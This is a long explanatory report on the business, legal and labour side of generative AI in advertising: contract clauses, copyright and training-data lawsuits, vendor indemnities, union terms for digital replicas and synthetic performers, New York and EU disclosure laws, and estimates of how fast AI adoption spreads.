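Many advertisers want the savings from generative AI but worry about how their agencies use it on their behalf. In 2024 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents multinational companies, reported that 80 per cent of the companies it surveyed had such concerns. Legal risk was the most common obstacle to wider use, cited by 66 per cent.

Early that year, the trade magazine Ad Age reported that brands were adding AI restrictions to agency contracts. These clauses typically require the client's written approval before the agency uses AI, and some list permitted tools. They may also forbid staff from putting confidential material, such as an unreleased product, into a public tool whose owner could train on it. Clients have reason to ask for these restrictions, since only a third of AI users in the Advertiser Perceptions survey always disclosed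 their use of it.

A clause that requires written permission to use AI is difficult to obey if it defines AI broadly. If the definition includes any software that alters a picture with a trained model, a retoucher may need permission to remove a stray hair in Photoshop. A workable clause has to separate routine retouching from generated pictures that the public will see.

Netflix's 2025 guidance requires its production partners to tell the company how they intend to use generative AI. They can go ahead with low-risk uses, such as temporary material that will not appear in the finished work, if the tools don't store or train on production data and the output doesn't copy material that somebody else owns. They need written approval for uses that involve final footage, personal data or a performer's likeness.

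Advertisers' AI policies focus on legal and reputational risks. Meier reports that, among British companies with an AI policy, 75 per cent cover copyright and other intellectual property, 68 per cent labelling and 63 per cent bias. Only 37 per cent cover environmental effects and 20 per cent job losses.

Approval can also use up the time a generator saves. Wren told investors that an ad showing a cat in a hat was made with AI in minutes, but the client's lawyers promptly rejected it.

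### Whether anyone owns a generated picture

Agencies normally promise that the client will own the finished ad, but a generated picture may have no copyright for the client to own. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the office's refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler credited entirely to his AI system, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

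Human contributions can still be protected. If a designer puts a generated beach behind a photograph of the drinks company's can, copyright covers the photograph and perhaps the arrangement, but probably not the beach. A competitor could copy the beach but not the can, whose name and logo are also trademarks. The lack of protection hardly matters for a banner that runs for a week, but it matters a great deal for a new mascot that the company hopes to use for thirty years, so a cautious company would have an artist draw the character first.

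A company could own the copyright in a generated picture in one country but not in another. A Beijing court recognised copyright in a Stable Diffusion picture in 2023 because the user had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. Britain's 1988 copyright act protects computer-generated works that have no human author, although the government has consulted on scrapping that rule.

### Claims over training data and copied characters

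Advertisers face two legal risks. Artists or picture agencies may win a case against the developer for training on their work, which could force the developer to withdraw or change its model. The generator may also produce something too close to a protected picture or character, and the owner can then sue the advertiser that published it. Under American law, the advertiser can be liable even if the copying wasn't deliberate, but deliberate copying raises the damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

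| Case | What it is about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen v Stability AI | Artists sued the makers of several image generators | In August 2024 a Californian judge let the main copyright claims go ahead |
| Getty Images v Stability AI | A picture agency sued in London | In November 2025 the judge ruled that the model's weights are not an infringing copy, but found limited trademark infringement where pictures carried Getty's watermark. Getty won permission to appeal on the weights |
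| Disney and Universal v Midjourney | The studios sued over pictures of their characters | They filed in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar case in September |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Authors sued over books used to train a language model | In June 2025 a judge held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |

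The London ruling left open the largest question, whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. By the end of 2025 no American court had decided whether training an image generator on copyrighted pictures is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. The Midjourney cases are the most relevant to advertisers, because an art director who asks for "a cheerful yellow cartoon helper" could get a film studio's character and not notice.

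### What vendors' indemnities cover

In 2023, Adobe, Getty, Google and OpenAI tried to reassure business customers by announcing indemnities, which are promises to pay a customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues over the tool's output. Adobe and Getty also trained their generators largely on pictures they had licensed or owned, which makes such a lawsuit less likely.

Vendors' indemnities typically apply only to paid business plans, and a customer can lose the protection by switching off safety filters or deliberately imitating a protected work. Many exclude trademark claims, or claims that arise because the customer altered the output, as commercial teams do with nearly every picture they publish, or combined it with something else. Designers also need to check which model they are using, because an indemnity for Adobe's own Firefly models may not cover other companies' models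 in the same menu.

An indemnity may also fail to cover the largest loss. If a court order or a complaint forces the drinks company to withdraw its campaign, it may lose ad space that cost far more than the picture. Adweek interpreted Meta's new terms as making advertisers solely responsible even for changes that Meta's own AI makes.

A client may demand an unlimited promise from the agency that the ad infringes nobody's rights, while the vendor offers the agency only a capped promise with exceptions. The agency bears the difference. On the example job, the agency makes a $13,000 profit under hourly billing, so a single $150,000 award that the vendor refused to cover would cancel the profit from more than eleven such jobs.

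## Union agreements, performers' consent and disclosure laws

Advertisers can generate a person instead of hiring an actor or model, and may also copy a real performer's face or voice. In the United States, a union contract sets payments and conditions for both practices. Since the summer of 2026, laws in New York and the European Union have required advertisers to disclose some generated people and products to the public, but these laws don't regulate pay.

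### The American commercials contracts

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and broadcasters, bargains over commercials with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents large advertisers and agencies. Their current contracts run from April 2025 to March 2028. Union members approved them by 96.9 to 3.1 per cent, and the union put the gains at $218.4 million in extra earnings and benefit contributions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The Joint Policy Committee (2025) called the deal the first major agreement with SAG-AFTRA since 2022 that didn't involve a strike.

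The AI terms appear in a memorandum of agreement, SAG-AFTRA (2025). To use a digital replica of an actor, the producer (the advertiser or agency that employs the actor) must take four steps:

1. Ask. The producer should request consent 48 hours ahead where possible, with a "reasonably specific" description of what the replica will do.
2. Pay for the scan. Any time the actor spends on making the replica counts as work.
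3. Pay for each commercial. The actor receives 1.5 session fees, plus the holding and use fees that an appearance in person would have earned.
4. Delete the replica. The producer can normally keep it only while it has the right to run the commercial, at most 24 months, unless the actor agrees to more.

The memorandum illustrates consent with an actor who agrees that her replica may float through her house to show how light a yogurt is. The producer can put the replica on a magic carpet without asking again, because that also conveys lightness, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain top. The producer also needs her permission to change her hair, eyes or accent, but not the colour of her shirt. Her consent can extend to later commercials, but only for the same advertiser and product line.

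A replica therefore costs half a session fee more than the actor in person, and the producer saves only on the studio, crew and travel. The contract also suspends all consent to new replica performances during a strike over commercials, so advertisers can't keep producing commercials with replicas of the strikers.

Actors are less free to refuse than these rules suggest. If the producer first asks for consent to a replica on the day of the shoot and the actor says no, the producer can end the job but must pay the actor for the day. If the casting notice mentions a replica, the producer can choose somebody who agrees.

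### The price of a synthetic performer

The contract bars producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". It also requires at least one human actor in a main role, unless the whole cast is synthetic. When a human appears, the producer pays 1.5 session fees plus contributions for the synthetic performer to the union's pension and health plans, which receive the money because there is no actor to pay.

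How much the producer owes is less clear, because the key sentence has two possible readings. It may require the holding and use fees that a human would have earned, or only pension and health contributions calculated on them. Suppose the session fee is $800, the other fees come to $10,000 and contributions are at the contract's full rate of 23.5 per cent. Leaving aside some credits between fees, the costs are:

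| Who appears | Fees | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actor | $10,800 | $2,538 | $13,338 |
| Synthetic performer, all fees due | $11,200 | $2,632 | $13,832 |
| Synthetic performer, only session fees and contributions due | $1,200 | $2,632 | $3,832 |

When it announced the deal, SAG-AFTRA told members that the terms "remove economic advantages" of synthetic performers, which fits the second row. The penalty clause fits the third row better. A producer that uses a synthetic performer to save money must pay the plans what a human would have earned, and that would hardly be a penalty if every producer already owed that much.

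The definitions leave other gaps. A commercial with only synthetic performers has no set price, and the producer and the union negotiate a contribution, "if any". An advertiser might therefore pay less by using no human performers. A generated face with a hired actor's voice doesn't count as a synthetic performer. Generated animals don't count either, so the terms would not have applied to Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas film.

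If a producer uses an actor's name or photograph in a prompt to create a synthetic performer, the producer must get the actor's consent and pay them at least the minimum session fee. These requirements don't apply to a generic prompt such as "a friendly woman of about forty", even if the model was trained on images of thousands of actors.

The training rule partly addresses that problem by barring producers from training generative models on work done under the contracts, or letting others do so, without the union's consent. The rule also covers older recordings, but it can't stop a developer from copying commercials off the internet without permission. A producer that sells its rights in a commercial is no longer responsible for what the buyer does with it.

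The union thus won payment and several conditions but conceded that advertisers may use synthetic performers. In a joint statement with the advertisers, SAG-AFTRA (2025) described the agreement as balancing gains for performers with the flexibility that producers need. In July 2025, its members approved a video game contract with consent rules for replicas, after a strike of almost 11 months. Actors last went on strike over commercials in 2000, and the current commercials terms are fixed until 2028. Since the agreement, the union's main gain for performers in commercials has been New York's disclosure law, which it supported.

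### Equity and ACTRA

Equity, the British actors' union, has concentrated its AI campaign on film and television. In December 2025 it asked members in those industries whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better protection. About 99 per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of 75 per cent. The ballot was indicative, so it didn't authorise a strike or a refusal to be scanned. In British commercials, agents mostly negotiate each actor's fee separately, so Equity has less collective bargaining to build on than SAG-AFTRA.

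ACTRA, the Canadian union, has long had a national agreement for commercials, but many agencies no longer follow it. Talks with their trade body, the Institute of Canadian Agencies, broke down in April 2022, and the union has described the result as a lockout. The agencies wanted more freedom to hire non-union actors. Three years later the dispute was still unresolved. An agency that hires outside such an agreement can also ignore its AI terms, including its rules on replicas. SAG-AFTRA's contracts likewise bind only companies that sign them or authorise the Joint Policy Committee to bargain for them.

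### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated character that its makers promote as an actress. Xicoia, the AI division of the production company Particle6, introduced it in 2025 in a comedy sketch made with ten AI tools. That September the company's founder, Eline van der Velden, told an industry meeting in Zurich that several talent agencies were interested in representing the character. Several actresses suggested boycotting any agency that signed it, and two large agencies, Gersh and WME, said they would not sign it.

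SAG-AFTRA argued that Norwood was not an actor but the output of a program trained on the work of many performers, without their permission or pay. Van der Velden replied that the character was a creative work and not a replacement for a human being. Particle6 had also claimed that using the character could cut production costs by 90 per cent. That claim is hard to reconcile with Van der Velden's reply unless the savings came only from sets and crew. A music video in March 2026 carried a notice that 18 people, including an actor, had made it. The character therefore creates some work, but an ordinary video might have employed more people.

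Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, alleged that Norwood was modelled on her face and mannerisms, and consulted Equity. An American advertiser that has signed the union contract would owe money to the benefit plans for using the character if viewers can't identify a real person in it. If they recognise Monroe, she could claim that the character is a copy of her made without her consent.

The generated actress Tilly Norwood has so far affected advertising mostly indirectly. Mint Mobile, an American phone company, mocked the character in a commercial with Ryan Reynolds and a real woman called Natalie "Tilly" Norwood. In July 2026 Particle6 announced a feature film with the character, called *Misaligned*.

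### H&M's digital twins

In March 2025 the fashion chain H&M announced that it would make digital twins, or replicas, of 30 fashion models that year. H&M promised that the models would own the rights to their twins and could license them to other brands, including competitors. It also promised to pay them for each use at rates agreed with their agents. The first pictures appeared that July.

Models own their replicas under H&M's offer, which in that respect gives them more control than the actors' contract does. But they have less security in other ways, because H&M chose the terms itself and can change them for the next group of models, and no minimum fee protects beginners with little bargaining power. New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, fills part of this gap for models who work in the state by requiring separate written consent for a replica, stating its purpose,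 pay and duration.

A model's consent to a digital twin doesn't protect other workers. A twin can appear in several campaigns in a day, so the 30 models H&M chose to scan could take work from other models. Photographers, stylists and make-up artists have no twin to license, and they lose a day's pay for each shoot that a generator replaces.

### Why most freelance artists have no agreement

Actors in American commercials are legally the producer's employees for the day, and labour law protects employees who bargain together. Photographers, illustrators and most freelance designers are independent contractors, so that law does not protect them. If illustrators agreed to charge a minimum fee or to refuse jobs that involve correcting generated pictures, competition authorities could treat them as a cartel. Their associations therefore publish pricing guides and model contracts, which clients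 are free to ignore. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not use competition law against some collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone, but these workers still need a client or trade body willing to negotiate.

Illustrators would find it hard to strike. SAG-AFTRA represents many of the experienced actors whom big advertisers want, while illustrators work separately for thousands of clients, who can hire someone in another country or use a generator. Actors also have a payment system that already tracks how long each commercial runs, so the union could add AI fees to it. An illustrator typically sells a licence once and may never learn that the client has fed the picture into a model. Illustrators are therefore among the workers least able to bargain over lost work, even though the evidence that they have lost it is among the strongest.

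### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), it covers anyone who sells a product or service and makes an ad for it. Advertisers who actually know that an ad contains a synthetic performer must say so conspicuously in the ad, even if the ad misleads nobody. The law does not specify the size or wording of the notice.

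Four kinds of case are exempt:

- Audio ads, such as radio spots.
- Ads in which AI only translates what a human performer says.
- Ads for films, programmes, games and similar works, if the synthetic performer appears in the ad much as it does in the work.
- Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that merely run somebody else's ad.

The translation exemption is probably narrower than many advertisers expect. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, points out that software that also reshapes an actor's mouth to match the new language alters the image, so the exemption may not apply. The firm thinks the law puts the main responsibility on the brand rather than its agency. It also leaves open whether a generated hand wearing a watch counts as a synthetic performer.

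A first violation costs $1,000 and each later one $5,000, but the law doesn't define a violation. An advertiser that ran 90 variants of an ad with an undisclosed synthetic performer, as many as Wyndham made for one campaign, would owe $1,000 if they counted as one violation and $446,000 if they counted separately. A single $1,000 fine would be cheaper than compliance on a campaign with $100,000 of media spending. Labelled ads on Google's network got about a third fewer clicks, a loss that would be worth more than $30,000 on that campaign.

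The condition of actual knowledge could also mean that nobody has to disclose a generated person. Meta has altered ads without the advertiser noticing, as Bookshop.org found. If such a feature added a generated person, the advertiser might not know, and Meta could argue that it only ran the ad or that it doesn't sell the advertised product.

The law does not name an enforcer, but Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it. By 31 August the firm knew of no major lawsuit over the law and no official guidance on it. The firm thinks a free-speech challenge is possible, because the law compels companies to make a disclosure without defining how. Hours after New York's governor signed the law in December 2025, the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but lawyers disagree about whether the order covers this one.

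### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to put a machine-readable mark in what their generators produce. It also requires professional users, including advertisers and agencies, to visibly disclose "deep fakes". Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Advertisers had no such extension for visible labels, although they don't need to label deep fakes generated before August.

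The Act defines a deep fake as generated or manipulated pictures, video or sound that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" broadly in its guidelines, to include people and things that could plausibly exist. A realistic generated customer can therefore be a deep fake even if she resembles nobody in particular, and so can a picture that makes a product look better than it does in real life. A real car in front of a generated landscape generally needs no label, as long as the scene doesn't mislead people about the car.

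New York and the EU would treat many ads differently:

| What the ad contains | Label in New York | Label in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic generated customer | Yes | Yes |
| Replica of a recognisable model | No | Probably |
| Generated shampoo bottle, better-looking than the real one | No | Yes |
| Real bottle on a generated beach | No | Usually not |
| Realistic generated voice on the radio | No | Probably |
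| Mice arguing about cheese | No | No |

Placing an accurate product in a generated scene, as Unilever does, therefore carries less risk than generating the bottle as well. The entries in the New York column depend only on whether a synthetic person appears, while those in the EU column also depend on what customers might wrongly believe.

In the EU, viewers must be able to notice the label without special software or extra clicks, no later than when they first see the ad. A notice behind a menu or the developer's invisible mark isn't enough. Advertisers can use a platform's labelling tool if the resulting label is clear. They can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which comes with icons reading "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED".

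Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works may use a more discreet notice. The guidelines allow an ad to count as evidently creative in specific situations, although PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reported that advertising is excluded from this lighter treatment. A shopping-channel video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product does not qualify.

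Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. After four months, advertisers have guidelines but no body of decisions to show how strictly the authorities interpret them.

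### Advertisers' objections and the unions' replies

Before the Commission finished its guidelines, EASA (2025), the association of European advertising self-regulators, argued that labelling every ad that involved any AI would tire viewers, who would then ignore all the labels. It also warned of an "implied truth effect", in which people assume that any ad without a label is genuine. It wanted labels only where an ad shows an identifiable person, place or thing and could deceive someone.

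The Commission accepted part of EASA's proposal. Colour correction, extended backgrounds and similar retouching of product ads will usually need no label. But it rejected the limit to identifiable subjects, which would have exempted nearly all synthetic performers. The warning about implied truth is also an argument against that limit, because if labels appeared only on generated celebrities, viewers would have more reason to believe that an unlabelled generated customer in another ad was real. The argument about fatigue is stronger, but so few ads carry any disclosure that fatigue is only a possible future problem.

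Some advertisers also object that viewers don't need to know how a harmless picture was made. A label saying that the model wearing a cardigan was generated, for example, doesn't tell them whether the cardigan is any good. The unions' first concern is consent and payment. SAG-AFTRA complained that Norwood's developers had used performers' work without either, and telling viewers that the character was generated would not address that complaint.

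Disclosure alone can't answer that complaint, because an advertiser can label its generated model correctly and still pay no performer. Unions still have a practical reason to support disclosure, because if labelled ads continue to get fewer clicks, labels will make synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers that never signed a union contract.

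## What the sector shows about the pace of AI diffusion

Half of American buyers of digital video already used generative AI for their ads in early 2025, before the current union contracts for commercials began and more than a year before the disclosure laws took effect. Advertising therefore has a longer record of everyday AI use than many kinds of professional work. That record can help estimate how fast the technology will spread, but the estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

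### How deep adoption goes

The figures for 2026 mostly fall as the test of adoption gets harder.

| Share | Of whom or what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | British advertisers | Engaging with generative AI in any way, including chatbots |
| 65% | People answering the same survey | Using it regularly |
| About 33% | Video ad assets of American buyers | Expected to involve generative AI |
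| 28% | People answering the British survey | Meaningful effect on their daily work |
| 14% | British advertisers | Significant effect on business results |
| 8.9% | Meta ad files found under 509 company names | Flagged by Resemble AI's detector |

Two rows of this table describe companies, two describe people and two describe ads, and the ads come from different countries and media. The rows don't form a marketing funnel, in which each group is part of the one above it, such as the people who see an ad, click on it and buy. A company that generates a third of its video ads may see no change in its results, while another may report a large effect from a chatbot that plans its media but makes no images. Dividing 14 by 33 would therefore be meaningless.

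Averages also hide large differences within one survey. ISBA found that 55 per cent of advertisers that put effectiveness first reported a meaningful effect on daily work. If these were the roughly 48 respondents who named effectiveness as their company's main aim, the figure for everyone else was about 20 per cent.

The US Census Bureau asked the same businesses several questions, so its figures can be combined. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. Of those users, 52 per cent applied it to sales and marketing, or about 9 per cent of all firms. Most users (57 per cent) had AI in three or fewer functions, and only 2 per cent of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

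### Fitting a curve to the IAB's figures

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people use the technology, fastest when about half of its eventual users have it, and slow again when few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve. If s is the share at time t, then

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a + b × t

The left side, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount, b, every year, so two data points are enough to fit the curve.

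IAB reported in 2026 that a quarter of buyers' video ad assets had involved generative AI in 2025 and that a third would do so in 2026. This is a rise in log-odds from −1.10 to −0.69, or about 0.4 in a year. At that rate, the share would reach 90 per cent (log-odds of 2.20) about seven years after 2026.

Other choices from the same two surveys give very different dates.

| Figures used | Yearly rise in log-odds | Year the share reaches 90% |
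|---|---|---|
| 25% for 2025 and 33% for 2026 | 0.41 | 2033 |
| 22% for 2024, 25% for 2025 and 33% for 2026 | 0.29 | 2036 |
| 22% for 2024 and 25% for 2025 | 0.17 | 2045 |
| 30% for 2025, as first published, and 33% for 2026 | 0.15 | 2045 |

Using 30 per cent instead of 25 per cent for 2025 delays the date by twelve years. The 30 per cent was a forecast, but Marketing Dive reported it in the present tense, so a reader who combined that article with IAB's 2026 release could easily make this mistake.

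Sampling error matters almost as much. The three-point rise between the two completed years could easily be off by two points. The share would reach 90 per cent in about 2037 if the true rise was five points, but not until the 2080s if it was one point.

The fits above assume a ceiling of 100 per cent, with every video ad eventually involving AI. If 40 per cent never do, because some advertisers prefer film or their lawyers forbid generators, the figures of 25 and 33 per cent imply that growth will be nearly over by about 2030, at a little more than half of all ads. Early data can't distinguish between these cases, because S-curves with different ceilings look almost the same until growth starts to slow.

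### Forecast and outcome

Buyers in the two IAB surveys forecast nearly the same pace. Those surveyed in 2025 expected the share to rise from 22 to 30 to 39 per cent, and those surveyed in 2026 expected it to rise from about 25 to 33 to 43. Each step is a rise of 0.40 to 0.42 in log-odds. The actual rise between the two completed years, from 22 to about 25 per cent, was only 0.17. The seven-year estimate therefore extends the buyers' forecasts, and the only one that could be checked was too high.

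In 2025 buyers forecast that the share would reach 39 per cent in 2026, but a year later they expected about a third. The share will pass 39 per cent about seven months late if it grows at the pace the 2026 group forecast, or in 2029, three years late, if it grows as it did between the completed years. MediaPost's *IAB Highlights Agentic Adoption In Video Ad-Spend Report* (2026) said in the spring of 2026 that AI had moved "from experimental to operational" within six months, which is hard to reconcile with a share that had probably risen by three points in a year.

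American firms in general have predicted their own use of AI better. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use it within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A year later, the firms in the Census working paper expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent up to early May, and the rate was 24.6 per cent by early October. The firms' forecast was about right, or a few months early.

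The questions probably explain much of the difference between the Census Bureau and IAB surveys. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm will use AI at all within six months, which a manager can answer by knowing whether the firm is about to buy a subscription. IAB asked ad buyers to estimate what share of all their ads would be made with AI a year or two ahead, which depends on agencies, freelancers and lawyers they may not supervise.

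### Why advertisers started early

Advertisers lose little from a mistake if few people have seen the ad. If a banner gets few clicks, the advertiser replaces it. Trying a generator for a film also costs little. EMARKETER's *GenAI reshapes ad creative, but trust still lags behind* reports that Coign, a credit card company, made a national television commercial in half a day for less than 1 per cent of the budget of a traditional shoot. If the film had been poor, Coign could have discarded it and lost half a day's work, much less than it would have lost by airing it.

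Advertisers also learn quickly whether an online ad gets clicks. A structural engineer may wait decades to find out whether a new method was sound, and a teacher may wait until the exam. Quick results let advertisers use a tool before they trust it, though clicks are a poor measure of sales.

Nobody needs a licence to make an ad, although laws restrict what ads may claim and have recently begun to require labels on some of them. Doctors and auditors can lose their licences for bad work, so they have more reason to wait until their profession has accepted a tool.

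Software companies have also put generators where advertisers already work. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the text tool in Meta's Ads Manager. An advertiser types the text of an ad, and a language model suggests variations on the same screen, so trying the tool takes seconds. The advertiser can run, edit or ignore the suggestions, which makes the depth of adoption harder to measure. A count of accepted suggestions would miss an advertiser who rewrote a headline after reading them.

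### Why deeper use takes longer

Image generators speed up making pictures much more than checking them. *Multi-Object Advertisement Creative Generation* (2026) looks at furniture advertisers, who want pictures of their products in furnished rooms. Buyers need to see the real sofa, so someone usually has to correct each generated picture by hand, which makes the method hard to extend to a large catalogue. At three minutes a picture, a shop that needed four scenes for each of 5,000 products would spend 1,000 hours on checking and correction, however fast the generator was. The paper presents CreativeAds, a system that lets a user oversee many pictures at once and adjust single ones, which should reduce the time per picture but not eliminate it.

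Approval also slows adoption, because a client's brand managers and lawyers may each want to see a new asset, and many contracts require written permission to use AI at all. Buyers want supervision even when AI only places the ads. When IAB asked about software agents that buy ad space, 40 per cent of respondents wanted people involved in decisions, 36 per cent wanted a record explaining what the agent did and 31 per cent wanted limits on what it could do. Among small and medium spenders, half felt strongly about keeping people involved.

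Brand risk makes some advertisers turn the tools off. The outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad that showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars, and blamed Meta for enrolling it in AI features automatically, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*. Other advertisers reported bugs that switched on features that were off by default, and one executive said this had happened to most of their 15 clients on Meta. Meta's October terms make advertisers responsible for such changes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, which gives them a good reason to approve every version by hand or avoid the feature. The mistakes would also reach a sceptical public, since Gallup found that far more Americans view AI-made ads negatively than positively.

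Advertisers can generate more images than they have viewers to test them on. If a reliable comparison takes about 230,000 impressions per ad, a company that buys 10 million impressions a month can test 43 ads a month. Testing Opella's 20,000 pieces would take 4.6 billion impressions. Opella doesn't have to test every translation, but an advertiser that generates thousands of new ideas can't test enough of them to know which ones are good.

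### Other professional work

Comparing advertising with the rest of the economy is difficult because small changes in a survey question can alter the measured rate of AI use more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". The think tank EIG pointed out that this left out uses such as making marketing materials, and the Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the rate among companies with at least 250 employees rising from around 12 per cent in September 2025 to around 30 per cent in February 2026. It had not risen nearly that fast before, so most of the jump must come from the wording. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly called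 AI, which may disrupt the series again.

The pace of growth is less sensitive to the question's wording. Under the old question, the rate for all firms rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, a rise in log-odds of about 0.5 a year. Under the new one, it rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's chart of the Census data. The log-odds again rose by about 0.5 a year.

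IAB's buyers moved only slightly faster. The share using generative AI for video ads rose from half in 2025 to nearly two thirds in 2026, or about 0.6 a year, but their adoption is further along. In early October, 40.7 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees used AI. At 0.5 a year, they would reach the buyers' level in autumn 2028, about two and a half years after the buyers did. The lead could be smaller, because people interested in AI are more likely to answer IAB's questionnaire, whereas the Census sample is nationally representative. It could also be larger, because the Census counts firms that use AI for anything, while IAB counts only its use for video ads.

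Workers often start using AI before their employers adopt it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI. Part of that gap comes from counting every firm equally, whatever its size. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the adoption rate was 32 per cent instead of 18.

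Large effects from AI are as rare in other industries as in advertising. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. People who use a tool can expect too much of it too soon, as IAB's buyers did, but AI has improved so much that the past three years may be a poor guide to the next three.

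One company's experience suggests that advertising is not always the best place to use AI. The online retail platform whose AI-written ad titles had no detectable effect on sales also ran randomised tests of AI in six other parts of its business. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* attributes the largest gain, up to 16.3 per cent more sales, to a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Better search and product descriptions typically added 2 to 3 per cent. The chatbot gave shoppers live help that they otherwise lacked, whereas the AI ad titles replaced work that people already did. For the same reason, AI may add more for a small firm that has never had an ad than for Coca-Cola, which already made ads without it.

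The platform also adopted AI quickly once it started. It had a handful of uses in 2023, more than 40 in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025, and its requests to its own AI tools grew twentyfold between 2024 and 2025.

Software development offers the closest parallel to advertising. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers, like advertisers, produced much more material without a similar increase in finished products or customers. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

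overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Coding 2.8 times as fast gives 1.3 times as many releases if coding is about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Coding's true share could be larger, because 2.8 is the top of a range. The same reasoning applies to an advertising campaign. If making pictures takes a third of the hours and a generator makes it ten times faster, the same staff can finish about 43 per cent more campaigns. To gain more than 50 per cent, they would also have to speed up briefing, checking and approval.

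### The switch from film to digital cameras

Commercial photographers went through a similar change a generation ago. In 1991 Kodak began selling its first digital camera for professionals. It cost about $20,000 and took 1.3-megapixel pictures, too coarse for a full magazine page. Nikon's D1 arrived in 1999 for about $5,000 and doubled the resolution. News photographers, who had tight deadlines and whose pictures ran on newsprint, switched early. Studios that made large, detailed pictures for advertisers used film for longer. In January 2006 Nikon announced that it would stop making most of its film cameras.

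The change therefore took about 15 years from Kodak's camera but only about seven from Nikon's. Anyone who had fitted a curve to the years before 1999 would probably have predicted a much slower change, because progress was slow while cameras weren't yet good enough. Video generators may be in a similar position, since versions with synchronised sound arrived only in 2025.

Generators have spread faster than digital cameras did, partly because an advertiser can rent one for a few dollars without replacing any equipment. But digital cameras met less resistance in one respect, because they replaced only film and its processing, and clients still hired the photographer, the model and the studio. A generator can replace the whole shoot, so more people have a reason to oppose it, and clients have more to check when no camera recorded a real scene.

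### Whether other professions will follow

The argument that other professions will follow advertising in adopting AI rests on early AI use and the history of digital cameras. Sales and marketing is the most common use among American firms that have adopted AI, ahead of strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). News photographers accepted digital cameras when the pictures were good enough for newsprint, and studios followed when the quality met their own needs. On this argument, if generators and language models keep improving, each profession should adopt them once their errors fall below what it can tolerate, and advertisers were the first to reach that point.

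Those who think advertising is a poor guide reply that a wrong banner will always matter less than a wrong diagnosis, however much the tools improve. Doctors, lawyers and engineers are responsible for the worst case, so a tool that is right 99 times in 100 may be useless to them. The same problem can arise within advertising, where BetMGM refuses to use AI for anything that shows betting odds.

Professions where errors can do serious harm don't always adopt AI late. According to Kent Applied, 27.6 per cent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 per cent of all firms, and the gap had widened since the previous November. A clinic can use AI to write letters and book appointments without using it for diagnosis. Licensing seems to limit what professionals hand over to AI more than whether they use it. The Census working paper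 found that 66 per cent of firms using AI relied on it only to assist with tasks.

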